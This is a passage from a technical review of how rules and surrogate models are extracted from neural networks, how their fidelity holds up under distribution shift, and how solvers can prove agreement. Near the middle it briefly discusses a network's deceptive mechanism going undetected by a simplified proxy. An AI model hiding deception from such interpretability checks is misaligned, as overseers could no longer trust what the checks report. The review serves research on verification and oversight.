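Disagreement between the rules and the network at least doubled, and probably more than doubled. The rules were much more accurate than the network on extreme cases, and Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that they capture general principles. This accuracy helps anyone who wants to replace the network, but the rules would mislead someone looking for the network's faults, since they can reproduce at most 38 percent of its errors on these cases.

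A version of the method that also rewards short rules cut the average number of conditions from 39 to 1.5. Disagreement stayed at 5.3 percent on middle cases and was at least 16.6 percent on extreme cases. A reader would have a very short description that seemed to fit well but gave little hint of how badly the network does on unusual patients.

Extreme values do not always cause problems. When the middle 95 percent of the data was used for training, the network was more accurate on the extreme cases than on the others, and the rules disagreed with the network on only 5 to 8 percent of the extreme cases.

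### Simplified transformers on bracket languages

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in transformers of whether a surrogate still matches the network on inputs unlike the training data, in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. Their surrogates are simplified copies of the network rather than rules, but people often simplify a network in these ways before they try to identify the algorithm it uses. One of the methods, clustering, is also a standard step in extracting automata.

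Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to predict the next symbol in strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. After "([]{}", for example, a closing bracket has to be ")", because "(" is the only bracket still open. They scored the transformers on closing brackets at least ten positions away from their partners, because predicting these requires some form of memory.

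The trained transformers seemed to use an algorithm that people had already designed for this task. The first layer works out the depth, which is the number of brackets still open. It can do this by counting each opening bracket as 1 and each closing bracket as −1, then averaging over everything read so far. For "([]{}", the average is 1/5, and multiplying by the five symbols read gives a depth of 1. The second layer then looks for the most recent opening bracket at that depth, which is "(".

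To find it, the attention head in the second layer computes a list of 32 numbers called a query for the current position, and another called a key for each position it could attend to. It scores each position by multiplying the query with the key. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in three ways:

- Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions along which the queries and keys vary most. They kept the top few and discarded the rest.
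- Clustering sorts the queries and keys into groups. They replaced each one with the centre of its group.
- One-hot attention gives all the weight to the position with the highest score, where the original spreads some of it over other positions.

They fitted the SVD and the clusters to 1,000 training strings, while one-hot attention needed no data. They then applied each simplification to the transformer and counted how often the simplified model made the same prediction as the original.

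| Test strings | Accuracy of the original | Agreement with four SVD dimensions | Agreement with one-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structures seen in training, with other bracket types | perfect | almost 100% | high |
| New structures | nearly perfect | clearly lower | high |
| Deeper nesting than in training | about 75% | clearly lower | lower |

Four of the transformer's 32 dimensions were enough to reproduce almost all of its predictions on familiar structures, but it relies on some of the other 28 to handle new ones. Testing only on familiar structures would miss this. Clustering also reproduced the model's predictions better on familiar structures than on new ones.

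The simplified versions seem to have lost information about exact depth. They often attended to a bracket two levels too high or too low, but seldom to one that was off by a single level. The strongest directions record whether the depth is odd or even, while the exact depth depends on weaker ones. Knowing whether the depth is odd or even narrows the search, because a bracket and its partner always have an even number of symbols between them, and in familiar strings this is usually enough. With eight dimensions, the simplified transformer also failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original still often succeeded.

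One-hot attention instead overestimated how well the transformer generalises, because it was slightly more accurate than the original on deeply nested strings. The original often gave the correct bracket the highest score but put too much attention on others, whereas one-hot attention puts all of it on the highest-scoring bracket. A simplified model can therefore either underestimate or overestimate the network's performance on new inputs.

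An ordinary fidelity test on a random sample would have exposed the failure on new structures. In an appendix, Friedman and colleagues tested fresh strings drawn in the same way as the training data, and the results were nearly identical to those for long strings with new structures. Almost all the fresh strings had new structures, since 32 brackets can balance in about 35 million ways. The test strings with familiar structures had at most 30 symbols, much shorter than the typical training string. The deeper strings are the clearer case of distribution shift, because the training distribution contains none.

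### Code in other programming languages

Friedman and colleagues repeated the SVD experiment on a more realistic task, predicting the next character of computer code. They trained transformers with four layers of four heads on about 200,000 Java functions, with brackets nested up to three deep. They tested the models on new Java functions, on Java functions with deeper nesting, and on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one head at a time and counted agreement only where the original model had predicted the right character.

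Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on the other languages. The difference was statistically significant, though it is based on three training runs. Deeper nesting in Java made no discernible difference. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in code written by people, the surrounding text gives other clues to which bracket comes next.

The gap was small when the transformer was predicting spaces and Java's reserved words, which can often be predicted from nearby characters. It was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function, where the transformer has to find one particular place in the text. Reducing one head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on repeated names to 75 percent in Java and to as little as 61 percent in other languages. This head appears to be an induction head, the copying mechanism from the previous section.

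A third set of experiments used SCAN, an artificial dataset in which a model translates instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. Agreement between the surrogate and the model did not discernibly fall when new inputs combined a familiar verb in unfamiliar ways, but it fell slightly but consistently when inputs were longer than the training examples. So some shifts leave a surrogate's fidelity intact, and finding out which ones requires testing them.

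Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations for the gaps. The data used to fit the simplification may lack a feature of the new inputs, such as greater depth, and adding examples with that feature should then help. Or the data may contain a feature that accounts for little of the variation, so SVD discards it even though the network relies on it for harder cases. More data might not solve this second problem.

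These were small transformers, and each experiment simplified only one component. Simplifying many components at once could make an explanation even less faithful, although Friedman and colleagues did not test this.

### Surrogates built to withstand shift

Extraction methods usually choose the surrogate with the lowest average disagreement with the network on the available data. Lakkaraju and colleagues instead choose the one with the lowest average disagreement under the worst of a set of shifts, each of which changes a few features by a limited amount. For rule sets, their method, ROPE, draws several random shifts and applies them to each input. It counts a rule as wrong on that input if any shift makes the network's output differ from the rule's.

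For the two-unit network, this would expose the short rule's error near the edge of the data. The point (0.4, 0.45) satisfies the condition x1 ≤ x2, and both models output no. Raising x1 by 0.3 gives (0.7, 0.45), where the rule outputs yes but the network still outputs no. The rule is also wrong at (0.95, 0.1), but reaching that point from the data would require raising x1 by at least 0.85, so small shifts would not find that error.

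When the outputs are numbers, Lakkaraju and colleagues also prove that a surrogate with a low worst-case error responds to a change in a single feature much as the network does. If the worst-case error is at most ε on average, changing one feature within the allowed limit changes the two models' outputs by amounts that differ by at most 2ε on average, because the surrogate is off by at most ε on average both before and after the change. A surrogate that relied on x1 in place of x2 would fail this test, because changing x2 alone would affect only the network's output.

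They tested ROPE on a five-layer network and three datasets: defendants released on bail in two states, students in two school districts, and patients in two counties. In each case, they fitted the surrogates to one group and measured fidelity on both. They compared ROPE with MUSE, which extracts rule sets, and with LIME and SHAP, which explain single predictions and which they adapted to describe the whole network. The table gives fidelity on the first group and then on the second:

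| Method | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 75% → 59% | 66% → 51% | 79% → 61% |
| LIME | 79% → 64% | 68% → 57% | 81% → 69% |
| SHAP | 76% → 66% | 67% → 59% | 83% → 68% |
| ROPE, one rule set | 64% → 61% | 65% → 63% | 73% → 69% |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 82% → 77% | 73% → 71% | 84% → 78% |

Fidelity fell by 12 to 23 percent of its original value with the older methods and by at most 7 percent with any version of ROPE. Fidelity was stable for ROPE's single rule set partly because it started low. On the bail data, the single rule set scored 11 points below MUSE on the first group and only two points above it on the second. Its lead on the second group was larger for students (12 points) and patients (8 points).

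Using a separate rule set for each cluster of similar cases gave the highest fidelity on both groups, but they still disagreed with the network on 22 to 29 percent of the second group, which is too much for most uses. MUSE's 51 percent fidelity on the second school district is about what a coin toss would give on a two-class task.

The comparison probably overstates the effect of the shift. The first figure in each pair comes from the data used to fit the surrogate, so some of the drop may be due to overfitting. Testing on new cases from the first group would have separated the two causes.

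Another experiment used a set of rules as the model to explain. The model was trained on the first group of defendants, and the surrogates were built from the second group's data. ROPE's single rule set recovered an average of 6.2 of the original rules, and MUSE's recovered 4.4. Recovering the original rules is better evidence than fidelity that a surrogate describes the model, but this test works only when the model is already readable.

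### Refitting with new inputs

If inputs from the new distribution are available, a simpler remedy is to refit the surrogate on them, using the network's outputs as labels.

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to explainers that rewrite a language model's internal values as combinations of a few learned directions, which people then try to interpret. The paper shows that when the inputs change, the model starts to use directions that the explainer covers poorly. It also proves that the avoidable part of the resulting error grows with the square of the distance between the directions the explainer covers and those the model uses.

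The method rotates the explainer's directions towards the ones in use, then adjusts them to fit the new internal values. For the language model GPT-2, this used about 2,000 unlabelled values and took half a second. On prompts designed to provoke false statements, replacing the model's internal values with the explainer's version changed its prediction loss by 0.047 before the adjustment and by 0.001 after it.

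The rotation alone brought the distance to zero, but on a test that removes the features the explainer rates most important, the effect on the model's output fell from 0.74 to 0.44, where higher is better. Adding the second step raised it to 0.96. Covering the right directions therefore does not guarantee a good explanation. The method also changes each feature's direction while leaving it active on the same inputs, so an earlier label for the feature may no longer fit.

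### Matching answers by different means

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, lists proxy fidelity among the field's open problems. A proxy is a surrogate model that approximates the network's internal computation in a more readable form. Two models can produce the same output using different algorithms, so a proxy may include mechanisms that the network lacks or omit some that it uses.

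The second possibility matters most for safety. According to Barez and colleagues, if researchers search a proxy for a mechanism that produces deception and find none, they can conclude only that they did not find it in the proxy, which is far from a useful guarantee about the network. The bracket experiments are a small example of such an omission, since the four-dimensional version lacked something that the transformer used on new structures.

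Barez and colleagues suggest testing proxies with interchange interventions. A tester runs the network on two inputs, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and makes the corresponding swap in the proxy. If both outputs change in the same way, the two values probably play the same role. If the proxy is a program that adds binary numbers, for instance, the tester could swap the carry bit and check whether the network's next digit changes as the program's does.

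Such a test is stronger than comparing answers, but the tester still has to choose the inputs, and will miss a mechanism that operates only on unusual inputs if the test includes none of them. Barez and colleagues also suggest working towards a theorem that limits how far the two computations can differ when the proxy reconstructs the network's internal values to a given accuracy.

### A test procedure

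The evidence above suggests testing a surrogate in four steps:

1. List the shifts that are likely in use.
2. Measure fidelity separately for each.
3. Search for disagreements.
4. Report the group of inputs with the lowest fidelity.

The list of test inputs should come from people who know how the network will be used. For a medical network, it might include patients from another hospital, patients in an age group that is rare in the data, and extreme test results. For a network that reads sequences, it should include longer and more deeply nested ones. They should also look for features that always occur together in the data but might separate later, since a surrogate can confuse them.

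Real inputs of each kind are best, because generated ones are often impossible. When Burger added random noise to five numerical features in census records, about 73 percent of the resulting records broke a physical limit, such as the rule that capital gains cannot be negative. Preserving the correlations between features did not change that percentage. Disagreement between the rules and the network on impossible inputs is weak evidence of how faithful the rules are in use, so testers should check generated inputs against known limits before scoring the rules on them.

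Separate scores matter because common cases dominate an overall score. *Genos* (2024), which extracts rules from networks that detect attacks on computer systems, does this on a small scale, reporting agreement on slightly altered inputs separately from ordinary fidelity. Each score also needs a large enough sample of its own. If a test of 3,000 inputs includes only 29 from one expected shift, perfect agreement on those 29 supports only the claim that fidelity under that shift is at least 90 percent.

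Random samples often miss rare disagreements, as the search for counterexamples in automata showed. An active search starts from known inputs and changes them in ways that could make the two models disagree. For the two-unit network, it could start at (0.6, 0.6), where the network and the short rule both output yes, and lower x2. At (0.6, 0.45), the short rule still outputs yes, but f is −0.1, so the network outputs no. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents a method that searches a compressed representation of the inputs for cases where several networks disagree. The method found more of these cases, and a wider variety of them, than two earlier methods.

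A search finds real disagreements, but their number does not estimate how often the models will disagree in use, because the search targets them. A search that finds none is evidence that the models agree only to the extent that it would have found disagreements if they existed. One way to check is to plant a few errors in a copy of the surrogate and see whether the search finds them.

Rule extraction itself can describe where the models disagree. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023) labels each input by whether two models agree on it, fits a decision tree to those labels, and keeps the branches that predict disagreement. For the short rule on the unit square, such a tree might find the branch "x1 is above 1/2 and x2 is at most 1/2". That branch covers a quarter of the square, and the models disagree on half of it. The results for this surrogate would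 then be:

| Inputs, spread evenly | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| x1 at most x2, as in the original data | 100% |
| Whole unit square | 87.5% |
| x1 greater than x2 | 75% |
| x1 above 1/2 and x2 at most 1/2 | 50% |

Testers should fix a minimum size for these groups in advance. Otherwise they can always find one with zero fidelity by shrinking it to a single input on which the rules and the network disagree. They should also score the worst group again on fresh inputs, because it may have looked worst partly by chance. If 20 groups of 100 inputs all have a true disagreement rate of 5 percent, the worst will typically show about 9 percent.

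*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends flagging the regions where a surrogate of the whole model is unreliable. In the example, a single warning against relying on the rule when x1 is greater than x2 would cover every input on which the rule is wrong.

Testers will not anticipate every shift. Barez and colleagues warn that interpretability tools can fail silently when inputs change, and they recommend tracking performance on live data. This is easy for a surrogate that explains a network still in use, because both models can process each new input. A rising rate of disagreement between them is a warning even if nobody knows the correct answers.

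## Proving that the rules agree with the network

Even a careful test leaves most inputs untried. Suppose a surrogate and a network disagree only when each of three input variables falls inside one particular hundredth of its range. If the variables are independent and spread evenly, this happens for one input in a million, and about three million random queries are needed for a 95 percent chance of finding a disagreement. A proof of agreement covers every input in a stated region. It does not depend on how often each input occurs, so it stays valid when the distribution shifts, provided the new inputs remain inside the region.

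*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) uses "verification" only for methods that give provable guarantees, for example by either confirming a property or returning a counterexample. Testing takes less computation and works on larger networks, but it can miss counterexamples.

### Validity interval analysis

In 1995, Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, showed how to prove that a network obeys an if-then rule. The method assumes the opposite, that some input meets the rule's conditions but gets a different answer, and looks for a contradiction:

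1. Give every unit a range that its value must lie in.
2. Forward phase: use the ranges in each layer to narrow those in the next.
3. Backward phase: use the ranges in each layer to narrow those in the one before.
4. Repeat until a range becomes empty or nothing changes.

Each narrowing step uses linear programming, a method for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. If a range is empty, no input meets the rule's conditions and gets another answer, so the rule holds. Finding one such input refutes the rule.

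Thrun's networks had units with values between 0 and 1, but the idea also works on the two-unit ReLU network from earlier sections. Its hidden units are h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), and it answers yes when h1 is greater than h2. Take the rule "if x1 is at least 0.7 and x2 is at most 0.4 then no", with both inputs between 0 and 1:

```
assume the opposite      h1 is greater than h2
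forward                  h1 is at most 0.4, h2 is at least 0.3
backward to the units    h1 is above 0.3, h2 is below 0.4
backward to the inputs   x1 is above 0.9, x1 is below 0.8
```

The last line is impossible, which proves the rule.

The broader rule "if x1 is at least 0.6 and x2 is at most 0.5 then no" is also true, but the method cannot prove it. Both hidden units end up with ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 that no further step narrows, so the method allows h1 to be 0.5 while h2 is 0.1. In the network, h1 reaches 0.5 only when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0.5, and h2 is then 0.5 as well. The method never confirms a false rule, but it can fail to prove a true one because it analyses each layer separately, a weakness Thrun acknowledges.

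To find rules, Thrun started from a single input and widened the conditions a little at a time for as long as the analysis could still confirm them. The test case was a network with five hidden units that predicted where the tip of a robot arm would be, given the angles of its joints. A position was safe if the tip stayed above the table. One rule needed only two conditions, upper limits on two of the angles, and covered 17 percent of all joint positions. But rules that started near the boundary between safe and unsafe were much narrower:

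| Rules extracted | Share of joint positions covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

Thrun points out that no finite number of these rules can cover everything, because the boundary is curved and each rule describes a box. The rules match the network exactly wherever they apply, but after 10,000 rules, almost a sixth of the positions still had none. The proofs also apply only to the network's predictions, not to the arm itself, so if the network wrongly predicts that a position is safe, a proved rule can contain the same error.

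### Checking a tree leaf by leaf

Modern solvers avoid Thrun's problem by analyzing all the layers together. They treat each ReLU as either on or off, and each combination of these states turns the network into a set of linear constraints. The solver either finds an input that satisfies all the constraints or proves that none exists.

To check a tree against a network, we use the solver to search each leaf for an input on which the two models give different outputs. If the solver proves that no leaf contains such an input, the models agree on the whole region. Otherwise, it returns a counterexample, which can serve as a new training example for the tree.

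The rule "yes if x1 + x2 exceeds 1 and x2 exceeds 1/2" is small enough to check by hand. As a tree, it has three leaves:

```
x1 + x2 above 1?  no: answer no (leaf A)   yes: go to the next question
x2 above 1/2?     no: answer no (leaf B)   yes: answer yes (leaf C)
```

The network's output is f = h1 − h2, and it answers yes when f is positive.

A counterexample in leaf A would be an input with x1 + x2 at most 1 and f positive. The first unit is off for all inputs in this leaf, so f = −h2. This is never positive, so no counterexample exists.

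**Leaf B.** A counterexample would need x1 + x2 above 1, x2 at most 1/2, and f positive. The first unit is on. The second is also on, because if it were off, x1 would be at most x2, making both at most 1/2 and their sum at most 1. So f = 2x2 − 1, which is at most 0, and this leaf has no counterexample.

**Leaf C.** We look for an input with x1 + x2 above 1, x2 above 1/2, and f at most 0. The first unit is on. If the second unit is off, f = x1 + x2 − 1, and if it is on, f = 2x2 − 1. Both values are positive, so no such input exists.

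No leaf has a counterexample, so the rule and the network agree on every pair of numbers. The proof doesn't depend on where the rule came from, so the same check works for a tree from TREPAN or a rule that someone guessed. For the shorter rule "yes if x1 + x2 exceeds 1", the check fails at the "yes" leaf. With both units on, f = 2x2 − 1 can be negative, and a solver might return the point (0.9, 0.3) as a counterexample.

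Three leaves and two hidden units give 12 combinations, but the conditions at each leaf fixed the first unit and reduced the number to six, the kind of reduction that solvers depend on.

Another option is to translate the network into an exactly equivalent decision tree, as described earlier. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has such a tree. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) gives an algorithm for building one when the network chooses among a fixed set of actions. Checking rules against the network is more useful when the exact tree would be too long to read and someone has a shorter set of rules to test.

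### Why the check is hard

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, prove that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a method that solved every case in polynomial time would do the same for thousands of other problems for which nobody knows such a method. Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can evaluate this clause:

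1 − ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

A clause's result is 1 if at least one of its three conditions holds and 0 otherwise. The results for n clauses add up to n only if every clause holds. Katz and colleagues add more units to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.

The same construction shows that checking even the smallest tree can be hard. If the network outputs yes when the total reaches n, and the tree is a single leaf that always outputs no, the two agree everywhere exactly when the 3-SAT puzzle has no solution. Any method that always decides whether they agree can therefore solve 3-SAT.

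*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that deciding whether two networks' outputs ever differ by at least a given amount is also NP-complete. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) points out a gap in the part of these proofs that treats an input as evidence that can be checked quickly. The repair is to use a list of which units are on as the evidence instead, and find the input by linear programming.

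These results describe the hardest cases. Vidal and Ferry stress that NP-hard problems are often solvable in practice. They report that the best solvers for mixed-integer programs, which combine linear constraints with yes-or-no variables, have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s. Better algorithms and hardware both contributed.

Katz and colleagues tested their solver on 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which gives about 10⁹⁰ combinations of on and off, but the solver had to treat on and off as separate cases for only a small share of the ReLUs. It proved several safety properties and found an input on which a network's advice differed from the lookup table it was trained to imitate.

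The solver took much longer to check larger regions. For one input, the solver took 6 seconds to prove that changing each feature by up to 0.01 would not alter the advice, and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1. This is a problem for equivalence checks, which usually have to cover a much larger region than the surroundings of one input.

### What verifiers can handle

Researchers compare their tools in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list networks with as few as 100 and as many as 138 million parameters. The range was the same a year earlier, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report. The upper figure is misleading for rule extraction, because the questions about large networks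 concern small changes to individual images:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Region to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | every state within fixed limits |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | parts of the input space |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | brightness changes of up to 1/255 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | changes to between one pixel and all of them |

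Checking a surrogate on every possible input is most like the case in the first row. The competition also includes some specially structured networks with two inputs, up to 67 million parameters and a large region to check, so the number of parameters is not the only limit.

The winning tool in 2026 answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94 percent. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. But proposers have to fit their questions into a time budget, and the competing teams vote on which sets enter the main track, so the score does not measure what share of all useful questions the tool could answer. In separate tests on a network trained to be robust, the same tool left 14 percent of 10,000 questions undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

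Verifiers can also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Many verifiers also assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run a network, so the network's output can differ from the verifier's result on inputs very close to a boundary. Ladner and colleagues propose, as a long-term goal, requiring tools to produce proofs so that another program could check their work.

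### Rules proved for one decision

Proving a rule that covers a single decision is often easier than proving a whole tree. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, look for a set of feature values that guarantees the network's answer whatever the other features are. Such a set is an abductive explanation if it contains no unnecessary values. For each feature in turn, their algorithm uses a solver to check whether the other values left in the set still guarantee the answer, and drops the feature if they do.

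The five-input unit from the first section provides an example. Its output is true when x1 is true and at least two of "x2", "x3" and "not x5" hold. Suppose x1, x2 and x3 are true, and x4 and x5 are false:

```
without x1    the output could change              keep x1
without x2    x1, x3 and not x5 are still enough   drop x2
without x3    x1 and not x5 are not enough         keep x3
without x4    x4 has no effect                     drop x4
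without x5    x1 and x3 are not enough             keep x5
```

The result, "if x1 and x3 and not x5 then y", is one of the three rules that describe the unit exactly. If the algorithm had tried x3 before x2, it would have found another of them. A decision can have many abductive explanations, and the order in which the algorithm tries the features determines which one it finds.

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. On each of 12 datasets with 9 to 32 features, an explanation took less than a second on average. The explanations kept about 60 percent of the features on average. For networks that distinguished two handwritten digits, an explanation took 53 seconds on average and kept about 500 of the 784 pixels. When the algorithm tried to remove pixels from top to bottom, the explanation consisted mostly of the lower part of the image.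 Such an explanation is logically correct but doesn't help a reader much in understanding how the network recognises a digit.

The explanations are long partly because they must hold for every combination of the missing values, including combinations that never occur. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) uses a mixed-integer solver in much the same way, and gives it both the network and constraints on the inputs. Constraints that exclude impossible inputs could shorten the explanations, but the guarantee would then depend on those constraints being correct.

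### How often heuristic rules fail the check

The same solvers can check rules that come without a guarantee. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) used them to check rules from Anchor and LIME. Anchor produces a short if-then rule for one decision. For LIME, they took the most important features as the conditions of a rule. The models were boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees, so the results do not directly measure how well these methods work on neural networks.

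When an animal classifier classified a pit viper as a reptile, Anchor explained the prediction with the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins". A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classified it as an amphibian. The repaired rule is "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail".

The table shows how many rules had at least one counterexample, and how long Anchor's rules were before and after the solver corrected them.

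| What the model predicted | Anchor rules refuted | LIME rules refuted | Average conditions, Anchor | Average conditions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Bad loans | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending, North Carolina | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Reoffending, COMPAS data | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Credit risk, German data | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

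These figures do not measure fidelity, because a single counterexample anywhere refutes a rule, even if the rule is right on all but one in a billion inputs or the counterexample describes an impossible person. Anchor and LIME also aim only to describe the model near one input. The figures show that readers should not take such a rule as a guarantee, but they do not measure how often it would mislead them.

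The comparison between the two methods favours LIME. Ignatiev and colleagues set the number of features LIME used, based on the length of a proved explanation, whereas Anchor determined its own number, which was usually smaller. A rule with more conditions covers fewer inputs, so it is harder to refute.

Checking a rule took between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds on average, so for models of this kind there is little reason to publish a rule without checking it.

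### Exact trees for tree ensembles

*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal and Schiffer, 2020) presents an algorithm for finding the smallest single decision tree that makes the same predictions as a tree ensemble, such as a random forest, on every input. The algorithm works because every split in the ensemble compares one feature with a threshold. Together, the thresholds divide the input space into a grid of boxes, and the ensemble's prediction is constant inside each box.

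Suppose three one-question trees vote, and the majority decides:

```
tree 1: yes if x1 is above 0.3
tree 2: yes if x1 is above 0.6
tree 3: yes if x2 is above 0.5
```

The thresholds give three ranges for x1 and two for x2, so there are six boxes. A tree that first asks whether x1 is above 0.6 needs three levels of questions. One that starts with x2 needs only two:

```
x2 above 0.5?  yes: is x1 above 0.3?   no: is x1 above 0.6?
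```

In either case, the answer to the remaining question is the ensemble's answer.

The algorithm finds the best tree by solving smaller regions first. A region needs no question if the ensemble gives the same answer throughout. Otherwise, the algorithm considers every threshold that could split it and uses the best trees for the two parts:

depth(region) = 1 + the minimum over all splits of max(depth(left part), depth(right part))

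Vidal and Schiffer skip splits that cannot lead to a better tree, but the grid can still become very large. Ten features with nine thresholds each give 10¹⁰ boxes.

ReLU networks usually have sloping boundaries, so no such grid exists. The image networks that Bologna, Boutay and colleagues built for Fidex do have one, because they round each pixel to a fixed number of levels. But with thousands of pixels, the grid is far too large for this algorithm.

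### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to output the largest number in a short sequence. They then used an understanding of how the networks work to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy.

The simplest proof is to run the transformer on every possible sequence. This gives the exact accuracy, but it takes about 16.8 million runs with 64 possible numbers and four positions. Knowing how the transformer works allows a shorter proof. For example, if larger numbers always receive more attention, it may be enough to check the smallest gap in attention between two numbers, instead of every sequence that contains them. The shorter proof covers many sequences at once by assuming the worst case for each, so the minimum accuracy it guarantees is usually lower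 than the true accuracy.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 transformers trained from different random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter limits. This suggests that an explanation could also be scored by how much it shortens a proof for a given tightness. The main obstacle was small, irregular differences between the real weights and the simplified description. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which the errors from these differences all add up, and the total can make the limit useless. This problem could be more serious in larger networks, which have more such differences.

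A short surrogate can match a network only if the network's behaviour is simple enough, and finding that surrogate may still be hard. In *Towards a theory of model distillation*, Boix-Adserà studied when finding one is feasible. Like Mayr and Yovine's work on automata, the paper requires only a probably approximately correct match. It shows that distilling a trained model can take far fewer resources than learning the same task from examples, because the model's internal values can reveal intermediate steps that the examples do not show. The algorithm for trees described earlier relies on this, and its guarantee applies only to networks that store those steps in a suitable form. Even for those networks, the guarantee allows the surrogate to disagree with the network on some inputs, so anyone who needs agreement on every input still has to run an equivalence check.

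### What carries over from the rules to the network

Suppose someone has proved that the rules' answers have some property for every input in a region R, and that the rules and the network agree on every input in a region S. The network's answers then have the property for every input that lies in both regions, because they are the same as the rules' answers there. Outside S, the proof about the rules does not establish anything about the network.

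The shorter rule for the two-unit network shows why S matters. By definition, the rule satisfies the property "the answer is yes whenever x1 + x2 exceeds 1" everywhere. The network agrees with the rule wherever x1 is at most x2, so it also satisfies the property there, but it violates the property at (0.9, 0.3), outside that region.

Some properties involve more than one input. One example is that raising an applicant's income never turns an approval into a refusal. For this property, both the original and the changed application must lie in S.

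A high fidelity score gives a much weaker guarantee than a proof of agreement. If the rules never take a dangerous action and their fidelity is 99.9 percent, the network takes that action on at most 0.1 percent of inputs from the distribution used to measure fidelity. The dangerous cases could all be among that 0.1 percent, and they could become common if the input distribution changes.

When the outputs are numbers, exact agreement is unnecessary. Suppose a proof shows that the network's output f(x) and the surrogate's output g(x) never differ by more than ε in the region S. Then

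if g(x) ≤ c − ε, then f(x) ≤ c

If a steering angle must not exceed 10 degrees and ε is 0.5, proving that the surrogate's angle never exceeds 9.5 is enough. If the surrogate reaches 9.8, the result is inconclusive, because the network's angle could be anywhere from 9.3 to 10.3. A network that picks the class with the highest score is certain to pick the surrogate's class only if that class leads by more than 2ε in the surrogate, because the surrogate's highest score could be ε too high and its second-highest score ε too low.

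One set of questions in the 2026 competition requires this kind of proof. The network steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and the surrogate divides the possible situations into regions, with a linear formula for each. The verifier has to show that the network's output always stays within a fixed margin of the formula's output.

Control over many steps needs more care because a small difference in one action changes the next situation, and the differences can add up. A safe approach is to let the surrogate's action vary by up to ε at every step and prove that the system stays safe whatever the variation. The proof must also show that the system never leaves S, because the margin applies only there.

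A tool that can prove agreement could often prove a property of the network directly, with one query instead of one for every leaf. Proving agreement first makes sense when many properties need checking, or when a property covers long sequences of actions, which are usually easier to analyse with a small tree. If only one property matters, the whole tree doesn't need to be checked. For example, checking leaf A is enough to prove that the two-unit network never outputs yes when x1 + x2 is at most 1.

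## Using the extracted rules in place of the network and verifying them

When it is too hard to prove that extracted rules agree with a network, users can replace the network with the rules if the rules do the job well enough. Anything proved about the rules then holds for the system in use, however often the rules and the network disagree. Fidelity still helps in getting good rules, but the safety argument no longer depends on it.

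Most of this work concerns controllers, such as a program that balances a pole or plays a video game. A controller's policy is the function that picks an action in each state, meaning the situation at one moment. In reinforcement learning, a network learns a policy by trial and error from rewards, such as points in a game. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that extracts a decision tree from such a network so that a solver can verify the tree.

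### How VIPER trains the tree

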